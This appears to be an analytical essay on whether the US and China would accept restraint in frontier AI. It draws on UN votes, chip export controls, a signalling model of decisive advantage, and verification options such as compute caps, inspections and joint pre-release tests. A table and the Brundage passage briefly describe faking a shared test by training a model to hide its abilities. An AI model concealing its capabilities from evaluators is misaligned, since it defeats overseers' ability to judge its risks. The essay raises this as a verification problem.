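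Political scientists have long used Assembly votes to estimate what governments want. The simplest method is to count how often two countries vote the same way, but this can mislead because the agenda changes. If the Assembly votes on Middle Eastern conflicts one year and on trade the next, two governments may seem to drift apart even though neither has changed its views.

*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) places each country on a single line for every year from 1946 to 2012. A country's place on the line is its *ideal point*, and broadly reflects its attitude to the US-led international order. The model treats yes, abstain and no votes as three steps on a scale, and estimates how sharply each resolution divides countries along the line. Some resolutions are reintroduced year after year in nearly the same words. The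 model uses these to keep positions comparable across years, because a country that changes its vote on an unchanged text has probably changed its position.

A simplified version with only yes and no votes shows where the information comes from. Let *θ* be a country's position and *c* the position at which a country is equally likely to vote either way. The probability of a yes is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *c*)</sup>).

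Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a country is at +1, the position of governments friendly to the resolution's subject, and a 70% chance that it is at −1. The table shows how much a yes vote should change the observer's estimate as the resolution becomes easier to support.

| Resolution | *c* | Yes from a country at +1 | Yes from a country at −1 | Likelihood ratio | Belief in +1 after a yes |
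|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 0 | 73% | 27% | 2.7 | 54% |
| Popular | −3 | 98% | 88% | 1.1 | 32% |
| Nearly unanimous | −6 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.01 | 30% |

The UN General Assembly's records for resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 both read "Adopted without vote". There are therefore no individual votes to put into the model, and a supporter's silence cannot be distinguished from that of a government that thought the text harmless.

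Sponsorship of the two resolutions did separate governments to some degree, since about 70 UN members did not sponsor the American text and about 50 did not sponsor the Chinese one. But it is hard to infer from sponsorship how large a government thinks an AI model should be. A government may stay off the list because it dislikes the lead sponsor, has a tiny mission in New York or was never asked. China sponsored the American text late, which suggests that it wanted to appear cooperative once the text was certain to pass.

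The lack of a request for a vote is also slightly informative, since delegations do request votes on texts they don't intend to oppose. In 2025, the United States and Britain requested one on a draft about protecting non-nuclear states from nuclear threats, according to the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. The General Assembly adopted the draft by 120 votes to none, with 60 abstentions. Neither the United States nor China felt strongly enough about the other's 2024 AI resolution to request a vote.

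Approval without a vote can also conceal an objection that comes out later, so years of consensus do not prove lasting support. From 2022 to 2025, the disarmament committee approved a text on the illegal trade in small arms without a vote. In October 2026, it approved the text by 178 votes to 1, with only the United States against, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

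### Votes on military AI and nuclear command

Both 2024 resolutions left out military AI, and the Assembly has found it much harder to agree on that subject. The 2025 tallies below are full Assembly votes, from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2024 tally is a vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

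| Subject | Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | For | Not against |
| Military AI in general | 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | For |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command | 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Abstained |

The general resolution on military AI, led by the Netherlands and South Korea in both years, called for very little. The 2025 version scheduled three days of informal discussions in Geneva, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Yet the United States, which had supported a similar text under Biden, opposed this one under Trump, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi.

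The United States' *Explanation of vote* objected mainly to the UN as the forum. The American delegation said the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegation feared the resolution would be a first step towards centralized control over the technology and American forces. It also said the United States welcomed talks with other nations on military AI outside the UN.

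Mexico led the UN General Assembly's nuclear resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23. In its main paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of the systems used to command nuclear weapons and communicate with them. This demand covers more than the Lima pledge. The Assembly also urges nuclear-armed states that have not done so to publish policies on human control and explain how they put them into practice.

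The resolution's preamble quotes the Lima sentence and urges other governments to make similar declarations. The United States and China had agreed on that sentence, but the United States voted against the resolution, as did Britain and France, and China abstained.

France explained the three allies' votes in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). The allies objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They also repeated their joint 2022 commitment to human control, which also covers the steps that inform a nuclear decision. The Trump administration therefore still endorsed that commitment in October 2025, eight months before it replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security.

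The other nuclear-armed states gave a range of reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did, according to *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. RSIS described China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. India abstained but said that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It argued that AI could improve nuclear command systems and that the key concepts needed more discussion.

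Possession of nuclear weapons predicts these votes much better than ambition in AI does. All nine nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained, including North Korea and Pakistan, which are far from the frontier of AI. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an analysis by the Indian think tank ORF, also emphasized the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The vote is therefore some evidence of how nuclear powers guard their freedom of action, but very little evidence of whether they would limit the training of AI models.

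The votes also show that governments sometimes oppose a resolution that requires nothing of them. Mexico's resolution was non-binding, and Mexico had told the committee that it needed no money and created no new mechanism. RSIS suggested that the nuclear powers opposed it because even a non-binding text could create expectations about their conduct. If that is right, governments take UN wording seriously when it concerns something they care about. The easy consensus of 2024 would then suggest that neither the US nor China saw anything in those texts that threatened its plans for AI.

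### Principle, wording or forum

A government that votes against a resolution may reject its principle, its wording or the UN's involvement. Official explanations help to distinguish these reasons, but a government may prefer to give the most respectable one. A better test is how it behaves when one of the possible objections no longer applies.

The United States seems to object in large part to the UN itself. Trump's officials agreed to talks on AI with China in 2026, and Bessent announced an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. They have accepted bilaterally some of what they refuse to discuss in the Assembly, which is consistent with their stated objection to the forum but not with a complete rejection of human control as a principle.

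China's abstentions are harder to attribute to objections to the UN as a forum, because Beijing wants the UN to play a larger part in governing AI. In Lima, it also affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the remaining explanations are the wording or breadth of resolution 80/23. Beijing may have disliked the "demand", or it may want to use AI in early warning and communications, which the resolution covers and the Lima pledge does not. The call to publish nuclear policies was probably also more awkward for China than for the United States, which had published its own policy in 2022.

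In 2025, China gave less support to the resolutions that called for more action, though this pattern rests on only three votes. It supported the resolution that only arranged discussions. It abstained on the one about autonomous weapons, which called for work towards an international instrument and eventual negotiations, and on the one that called on nuclear powers to publish their policies. A government that wanted a lead in AI might vote this way, but so might any government that disliked outside interference in its armed forces.

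China's abstention on the nuclear AI resolution suggests reservations rather than outright hostility, since China is willing to vote no. On the same day, it voted against a Japanese-led text on nuclear disarmament, along with Russia, North Korea, Iran and Nicaragua.

Under Trump, the United States has opposed many UN texts that have nothing to do with AI, so its vote against an AI resolution is weaker evidence of its position on AI than the same vote from a government that rarely votes no. On 1 December 2025 it voted with Israel against a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which 177 states supported. In November 2026 it opposed several of the drafts covered in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026).

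Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the American government prefers restraint, and then sees it vote against a UN resolution on AI. The 30% figure is illustrative.

| Government's general attitude to UN texts | Votes no if restraint-preferring | Votes no if lead-preferring | Belief after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually supports them | 5% | 30% | 7% |
| Usually opposes them | 80% | 90% | 28% |

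The lower row is closer to the Trump administration. Klare considers its votes consistent with Trump's call for the United States to win a race for global dominance in AI, but they are also consistent with a general dislike of the UN. The American delegation gave more direct evidence in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), when it told the committee that the country was "committed to leading on AI".

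### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

In August 2025, the Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. It did so without a vote, so the United States let both go ahead. About two months later, the American delegation told the disarmament committee that it would reject every UN effort to control AI. It had been hard to tell from the August consensus how strongly the United States objected.

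A recorded no vote can also be misleading. In November 2026, the Assembly's economic committee approved a draft on the UN's role in civilian AI, including support for the panel and the dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union, whose AI law is among the strictest in the world, also objected, saying the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

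According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia had introduced the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and one provision required that human rights be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Nearly identical wording appears in the US-led resolution of March 2024, which every member accepted. Much of the opposition in 2026 was therefore about who had proposed the text and how, and it would be a serious mistake to count all 57 votes against it as votes against governing AI.

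EconoTimes did not report how China voted. A yes vote would fit China's long-standing support for a larger UN role and would commit it to little, since the draft again excluded military AI and was about discussion. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December 2026. A vote there will show who supports the text on the panel and the dialogue, but none of the provisions reported so far would require the US or China to hold back a model.

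## Costly actions on frontier AI and what would reveal a preference for restraint

Neither government gave up much to sign the accords, but some of their other decisions on AI were expensive. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Washington let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell some of its products to China, while closing off other ways for Chinese companies to use American chips. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying those products. Companies in both countries lost money and computing power as a result, but this doesn't by itself show that either government prefers restraint, because a government may be as willing to accept such losses to win an AI race as to end one.

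### Who pays for American chip controls

On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department filed a rule to close a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips provide. Suppliers also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because US officials fear that chips sent there may end up in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

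Nvidia, data centres in South-East Asia and their Chinese customers bear most of the cost. Nvidia can afford its share. In November, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). For the American government, the cost is mainly friction with China and with the countries that host the data centres. A signal can separate the two types of government only through its cost to the government, so Nvidia's losses matter only to the extent that the government cares about them.

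Even if the controls are costly to Washington, it could have at least three reasons to impose them. The first is to keep an edge in the rivalry over AI, which is how ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the aim of the ban on selling China the best chips. The second is to gain leverage. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Xi's top requests at the September summit included looser chip controls, which Washington could trade for limits on Chinese AI. The third is fear of misuse. AsiaOne reported that after Shenzhen, Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that prefers restraint could easily act for the second or third reason.

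These motives predict different behaviour if China offers something in return.

| Reason for the controls | Likely response if China offered a verified limit on its own AI in return for chips |
|---|---|
| To win | Refuse, or accept only if the American lead survived |
| To gain leverage | Bargain over how many chips the limit is worth |
| To prevent misuse | Relax the controls for customers whose use it can check, and keep them for the armed forces |

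Neither government has publicly proposed such a trade, though negotiators would have good reason to keep an early offer quiet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issued the November rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI dialogue with China, so the rule is harder to dismiss as a signal from Washington than if it had come from officials who opposed the dialogue.

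The administration has sometimes held back too. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, ABC News reported. If so, Washington weighs its export controls against relations with China. But a government that wants to lead in AI also benefits from a trade truce, so the delay is not evidence that it would limit American AI laboratories.

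### Chips for sale, with few buyers

Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China in December 2025. The Commerce Department later approved about ten Chinese buyers, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The H200 is an older-generation chip, and Nvidia is still barred from selling its more advanced Blackwell chips directly to China.

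American chip sales to China are, if anything, slight evidence against a preference for restraint. Selling chips gives up part of the American lead, but a government that wants the lead might still sell its second-best chips to earn money and keep Chinese companies from switching to Chinese suppliers. A government that prefers restraint might refuse to sell, since more chips in more laboratories make a race harder to stop. The sales also put no limit on American AI.

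China's response was more surprising. In July 2026, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that the number of H200s that had reached China was "trivial". That month, Beijing was planning to let leading AI companies buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November, Bessent still described a "paucity of orders".

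Beijing's refusal of most of the advanced chips on offer is weak evidence that it wants to cap its own AI development. The policy leaves Chinese laboratories with fewer good chips for training models, but its reported aim is to protect Chinese chipmakers. Beijing also wanted companies to keep H200s outside mainland China rather than do without them, and a chip in a foreign data centre can train a model just as well. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that analysts believed Beijing allowed some purchases to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training, while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

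Even if China wanted to lead in AI, it would still have good reason to accept slower training now in return for chips that Washington could never cut off. The small orders would be evidence of restraint only if Beijing also limited how many Chinese-made chips its laboratories could use.

### China's draft controls and Trump's refusal

In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but still lets foreigners use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

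Chinese AI companies with foreign customers would lose revenue under these controls. A government might want them because it worries about dangerous models or because it wants to keep its best technology from rivals. Like the American chip controls, they restrict what foreigners get and leave domestic laboratories free to train whatever they can. They could still help officials enforce a later limit on training, which would require much the same information that export licensing provides about which companies have which technologies.

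Trump's comments on guardrails were cheaper signals than any of these policies, but they bear more directly on restraint. Hours before he met Xi in September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He added, "That is China's position also," and "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Standing beside him later that day, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries.

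A president who hoped for mutual restraint would have had reason to avoid this post. It gives Chinese officials reason to expect no American limits, and even a restraint-preferring China will race if it expects none. But Trump also had voters and investors in mind, and Roytburg noted that Trump's Treasury secretary was privately proposing a channel for AI incidents the same week. The post is some evidence that the administration is lead-preferring, though far from proof.

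The table gives illustrative probabilities for all five cases. Each row starts from a 30% belief that the government concerned prefers restraint.

| Action | Who pays most | Probability if restraint-preferring | Probability if lead-preferring | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tightens chip controls | Nvidia, foreign data centres, Chinese customers | 0.70 | 0.90 | 25% |
| US sells China its second-best chips | American AI companies, which lose some of their lead | 0.40 | 0.50 | 26% |
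| China limits purchases of American chips | Chinese AI laboratories | 0.50 | 0.60 | 26% |
| China restricts exports of its AI technology | Chinese companies with foreign customers | 0.60 | 0.65 | 28% |
| US president rejects new guardrails | Almost nobody | 0.20 | 0.50 | 15% |

On these figures, the free statement changes belief more than any of the expensive policies. Both types of government have reasons to adopt the policies, but they disagree about the choice that the statement concerns.

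### Promising not to exploit a decisive advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could credibly promise restraint with advanced AI. They consider the possibility that AI could give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let it get its way across all forms of power indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily provide one, but a rival that feared the United States would gain such an advantage might attack before it was too late. By "restraint," they mean that the United States would not use the advantage to threaten another country's survival.

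In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. A restrained United States would gain nothing from exploiting it. Suppose either type would lose 20 in a war, and an aggressive United States would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage.

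A sunk cost can't distinguish a restrained United States from an aggressive one here. The restrained type would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid a war. The aggressive type would accept up to 120, because peace would save it the 20 and let it collect the 100 later. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive type would also deter the restrained type. A signal is informative when the restrained type will bear more to send it, but here the aggressive type will bear more because it gains more from being trusted. Costs incurred in installments fail for the same reason.

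Tied hands work differently, because the United States pays only if it breaks its promise.

| Penalty for exploiting the advantage | Restrained United States | Aggressive United States |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Promises and keeps its word | Promises, breaks its word and still gains 40 |
| 110 | Promises and keeps its word | Promises and keeps its word, since breaking it would lose 10 |

Both types make the promise in either case, so the rival never learns which it faces, though with the larger penalty it no longer needs to know. Patell and Guest found one exception. An aggressive government might prefer an early war if it fears that its rival would catch up while its advantage went unused. A large enough penalty would then lead it to refuse to make the promise, which would reveal its type.

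Such a penalty would be hard to arrange. Audience costs are weak for promises to a rival, and a country with overwhelming power would have little to fear from other governments. Patell and Guest therefore considered a reducible cost, in which the United States would place valuable assets with another country and lose them if it broke its word. For example, it could house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them. But an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, and losing assets that are valuable today might matter little to a country that powerful AI had made far richer.

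Intentions can change as well. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government later becomes aggressive, for instance after an election. Let *c* be the rival's cost of war and *V* its loss from being dominated. Even if the rival fully believes the current government, it will hold off only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*.

If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as a war, the chance of such a change must be at most 10%. That is a demanding requirement, because a new American president can take office every four years.

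The paper's second approach is a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that makes exploiting the advantage very difficult or impossible. For example, American developers could build AI systems without the most threatening abilities, or systems that refuse to help attack other countries even when the US government asks. A rival confident of such a guarantee would have nothing left to fear. But developers can't yet make their systems refuse reliably, and the rival would have to verify both that the known systems complied and that no secret ones existed. The systems might also invent weapons that work without AI, or help build successors that have no such limits.

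Patell and Guest also proposed less drastic measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. None would be enough alone, though several together might be. They conclude that reassuring a rival would be very difficult, and might require technical breakthroughs, if the rival is sure both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that the United States wants to abuse it. Reassurance is more feasible if the rival is unsure on both points, because the United States then only has to reduce the rival's fear enough to prevent an attack.

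This kind of restraint is compatible with racing. An American government could build the most powerful AI as fast as possible and sincerely promise not to conquer anyone with it. Even a perfectly credible promise would therefore not show whether the government preferred restraint in developing frontier AI. Patell and Guest explicitly set aside proposals not to develop such systems at all.

A limit on AI development has an advantage over the sunk costs in their model because it slows the sender's progress towards the lead that a deceiver is waiting for.

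### Four steps that limit AI itself

A step meets the separating condition if only a government that prefers restraint would gain more from being believed than the step costs it. The table applies this condition to four possible steps, some in two versions. It uses a gain from being believed of 10 for both types of government, and all the costs are illustrative.

| Step | Cost if restraint-preferring | Cost if lead-preferring | Who takes it |
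|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute, with weak checks | 6 | 5 | Both |
| Cap on training compute, with strong checks | 6 | 16 | Only the restraint-preferring |
| Inspectors at data centres, with no cap | 5 | 8 | Both |
| Three-month wait before public release | 2 | 4 | Both |
| Three-month wait before any use, even inside the laboratory | 4 | 13 | Only the restraint-preferring |
| Shared test, with the rival free to block any release | 15 | 25 | Neither |
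| Shared test that blocks only for agreed dangers | 7 | 16 | Only the restraint-preferring |

A cap on training compute, the computing power used to train a model, would cost a lead-preferring government 20 in this example if it had to obey. If it planned to train a larger model in secret, its expected cost would be

20 × *d*,

where *d* is the chance that inspectors would find and stop the secret training. With *d* at 25%, the cost is only 5, so a lead-preferring government would accept the cap and cheat. With *d* at 80%, the cost is 16 and it would refuse. The cap separates the types only if *d* is above 50%. Weak checks also make the cap more dangerous for an honest government, whose rival could be the one that cheats.

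Brundage's essay *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* gives some grounds for hope about verification, because AI needs inputs that others can track, above all computing power. But a government could assemble a secret data centre from black-market chips, or a developer could split one training run among several smaller sites. The new American chip rule covers a similar trick by adding together data centres that share workloads. As training methods improve, a developer can also build a more capable model without exceeding the cap, so the two governments would have to keep lowering it.

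Inspections of data centres would make a cap far more credible, much as inspections did for the INF Treaty, but they limit nothing by themselves. Their main drawback is that they expose information, and a government trying to protect a lead has more to lose from this. It might still accept inspections to gain trust, particularly if it could choose which sites inspectors visited. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without passing on all the evidence behind it, and notes that inspectors of chemical factories already manage to protect trade secrets. This would make inspections safer for an honest government, but also easier to accept for one that wants to keep a lead. Agreeing to inspections that protected secrets well would therefore reveal little about whether a government prefers restraint, unless the inspections enforced a limit.

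A binding wait would prevent developers from deploying a finished model for a fixed period, such as three months. Its scope matters more than its length. If the wait covers only public release, a laboratory can still use the model internally to write code and help design the next one, so a lead-preferring government would give up little besides some revenue. If the wait also covers internal use, the government would give up three months of faster research, a much greater sacrifice. This broader wait would distinguish a lead-preferring government from one that prefers restraint, but it is harder to verify, because outsiders can easily see when a company releases a model but not when its own engineers start using it.

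Roytburg reports that OpenAI head Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its own AI development before and would do so again. This weakens the argument that no company in a race can pause. But a company that chooses when to pause can do so when it has the least to lose, and a fixed rule takes away that choice.

In a shared pre-release test, American and Chinese experts would examine a model together and could stop its release. If they could do so for any reason, a government that prefers restraint and one that prefers a lead would probably both refuse the test. The risk would be serious, because even an honest rival might be tempted to protect its own companies. If the experts could block a model only for a few dangers agreed on beforehand, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the test would be much safer for a government that prefers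 restraint, but one that prefers a lead would still risk losing its best model when it mattered most.

| Step | What the other side could check | How a government could fake it | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Chips, electricity use and records of training runs | Secret data centres, or one run split among several | Size and location of computing facilities |
| Inspectors | Whether declared sites match their records | Show only harmless sites, or move work before a visit | Hardware, customers and perhaps training methods |
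| Binding wait | Date of public release; internal use only with access to logs | Declare the model finished early, or release it as a minor update | Existence of an unreleased model |
| Shared test | Results, and whether the released model is the one tested | Submit a weaker model, or train it to hide its abilities | The model's most dangerous abilities, and how testers found them |

Brundage warned of one of these tricks, in which a laboratory deceives its auditors through its choice of which model to show them. He also recommended trial runs before anyone relies on verification methods, and cited the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. The United States and China could practise a shared test on an old model with no secrets left to protect. Both types would agree to this rehearsal, so it would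 not be evidence of a preference for restraint, but it would make a later, more revealing step less dangerous.

The gain of 10 is the weakest assumption in this comparison, because a deceiver may value trust more than that. At a gain of 15, a lead-preferring government would accept even the strict three-month wait, and the strict cap and the strict test would only narrowly deter it. A longer wait or a lower cap would help, unless it were so strict that a restraint-preferring government would also refuse.

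### Refusing for fear of being exploited

Neither government has taken any of these steps, but that does not prove that neither would accept restraint. A government that prefers restraint might still avoid these steps because its rival could race ahead. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described this distrust in its headline, which added that each country sees the other as the problem.

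The objection holds for dangerous steps but weakens as steps become safer. The illustrative figures below compare a pause that one government takes alone with a limit that starts only when both accept it and ends if either cheats. They again start from a belief of 30%.

| Step | Taken if restraint-preferring | Taken if lead-preferring | Belief if taken | Belief if not taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
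| Pause alone | 10% | 2% | 68% | 28% |
| Joint, verified limit that lapses if either side cheats | 70% | 20% | 60% | 14% |

Refusing a joint limit is much stronger evidence against a preference for restraint than failing to pause alone, because fear of exploitation explains the refusal less well. That fear would still explain some refusals, since a rival might cheat without being caught, or use the information it gathered to race faster after the limit lapsed.

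Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other a verified limit on frontier AI, so neither has had a public offer to refuse. The absence of restraint so far is therefore closer to the first row than the second. Better evidence would come from seeing who rejects proposals that protect both sides from cheating.

Even then, a government might propose a limit in the name of safety because it expects the other side to refuse. Washington could demand inspections of Chinese military sites, for example, and then blame Beijing for saying no. An offer is more convincing if the government making it has already prepared to comply, perhaps by passing the necessary laws or giving inspectors a trial visit to one of its data centres.

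At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a gradual approach. As Roytburg described it, countries would start with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. Agreeing to the ban would reveal very little, because governments would want it whether or not they wanted restraint on frontier AI. Working verification would matter more, because it would take away the best excuse of a government that did not want restraint.

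### Offering restraint to slow the leader

A government's offer of restraint may not show that it prefers restraint, because a country that is behind in AI gains time to catch up if everyone slows down. Xi sounded more open to limits than Trump in September, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If China wanted to overtake the United States, it might well call for restraint until it was ready.

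Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is a credible signal only if it favours the receiver, and this applies to offers from either side. Suppose American laboratories can use 100 units of computing power and Chinese laboratories 40. A common ceiling of 100 would favour China. A freeze at current levels would instead preserve the American lead, so a United States that wanted to keep its lead would welcome it.

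| Proposal | Effect on the American lead | Informative if the United States offers it? | Informative if China offers it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 100 | Shrinks as China catches up | Yes | Very little |
| Each side freezes at its current level | Stays at 60 | Very little | Yes |

Each government could therefore show a preference for restraint most clearly by proposing the arrangement that suits the other. Either proposal would be a major concession, since China would have to accept a lasting disadvantage or the United States would have to give up its lead.

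The two sides might find it easier to accept different limits than identical ones. China is courting other countries with open models, which anyone can download and run. A mandatory test before it released a powerful open model would limit one of China's strengths, and the test would have to come first because nobody can recall a model after its release. The United States could accept a ceiling on training compute, where it is strong. Each would then be limiting its own advantage, although they would probably argue for a long time about whether the sacrifices were equal.

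An offer from the weaker side may still be sincere. A China that preferred restraint would call for limits too, so the call alone should barely change an observer's belief about China's preferences. American officials who dismiss it as a trick are concluding more than the evidence supports. They could learn more by replying with terms that would also constrain China and seeing whether Beijing still wanted to talk.
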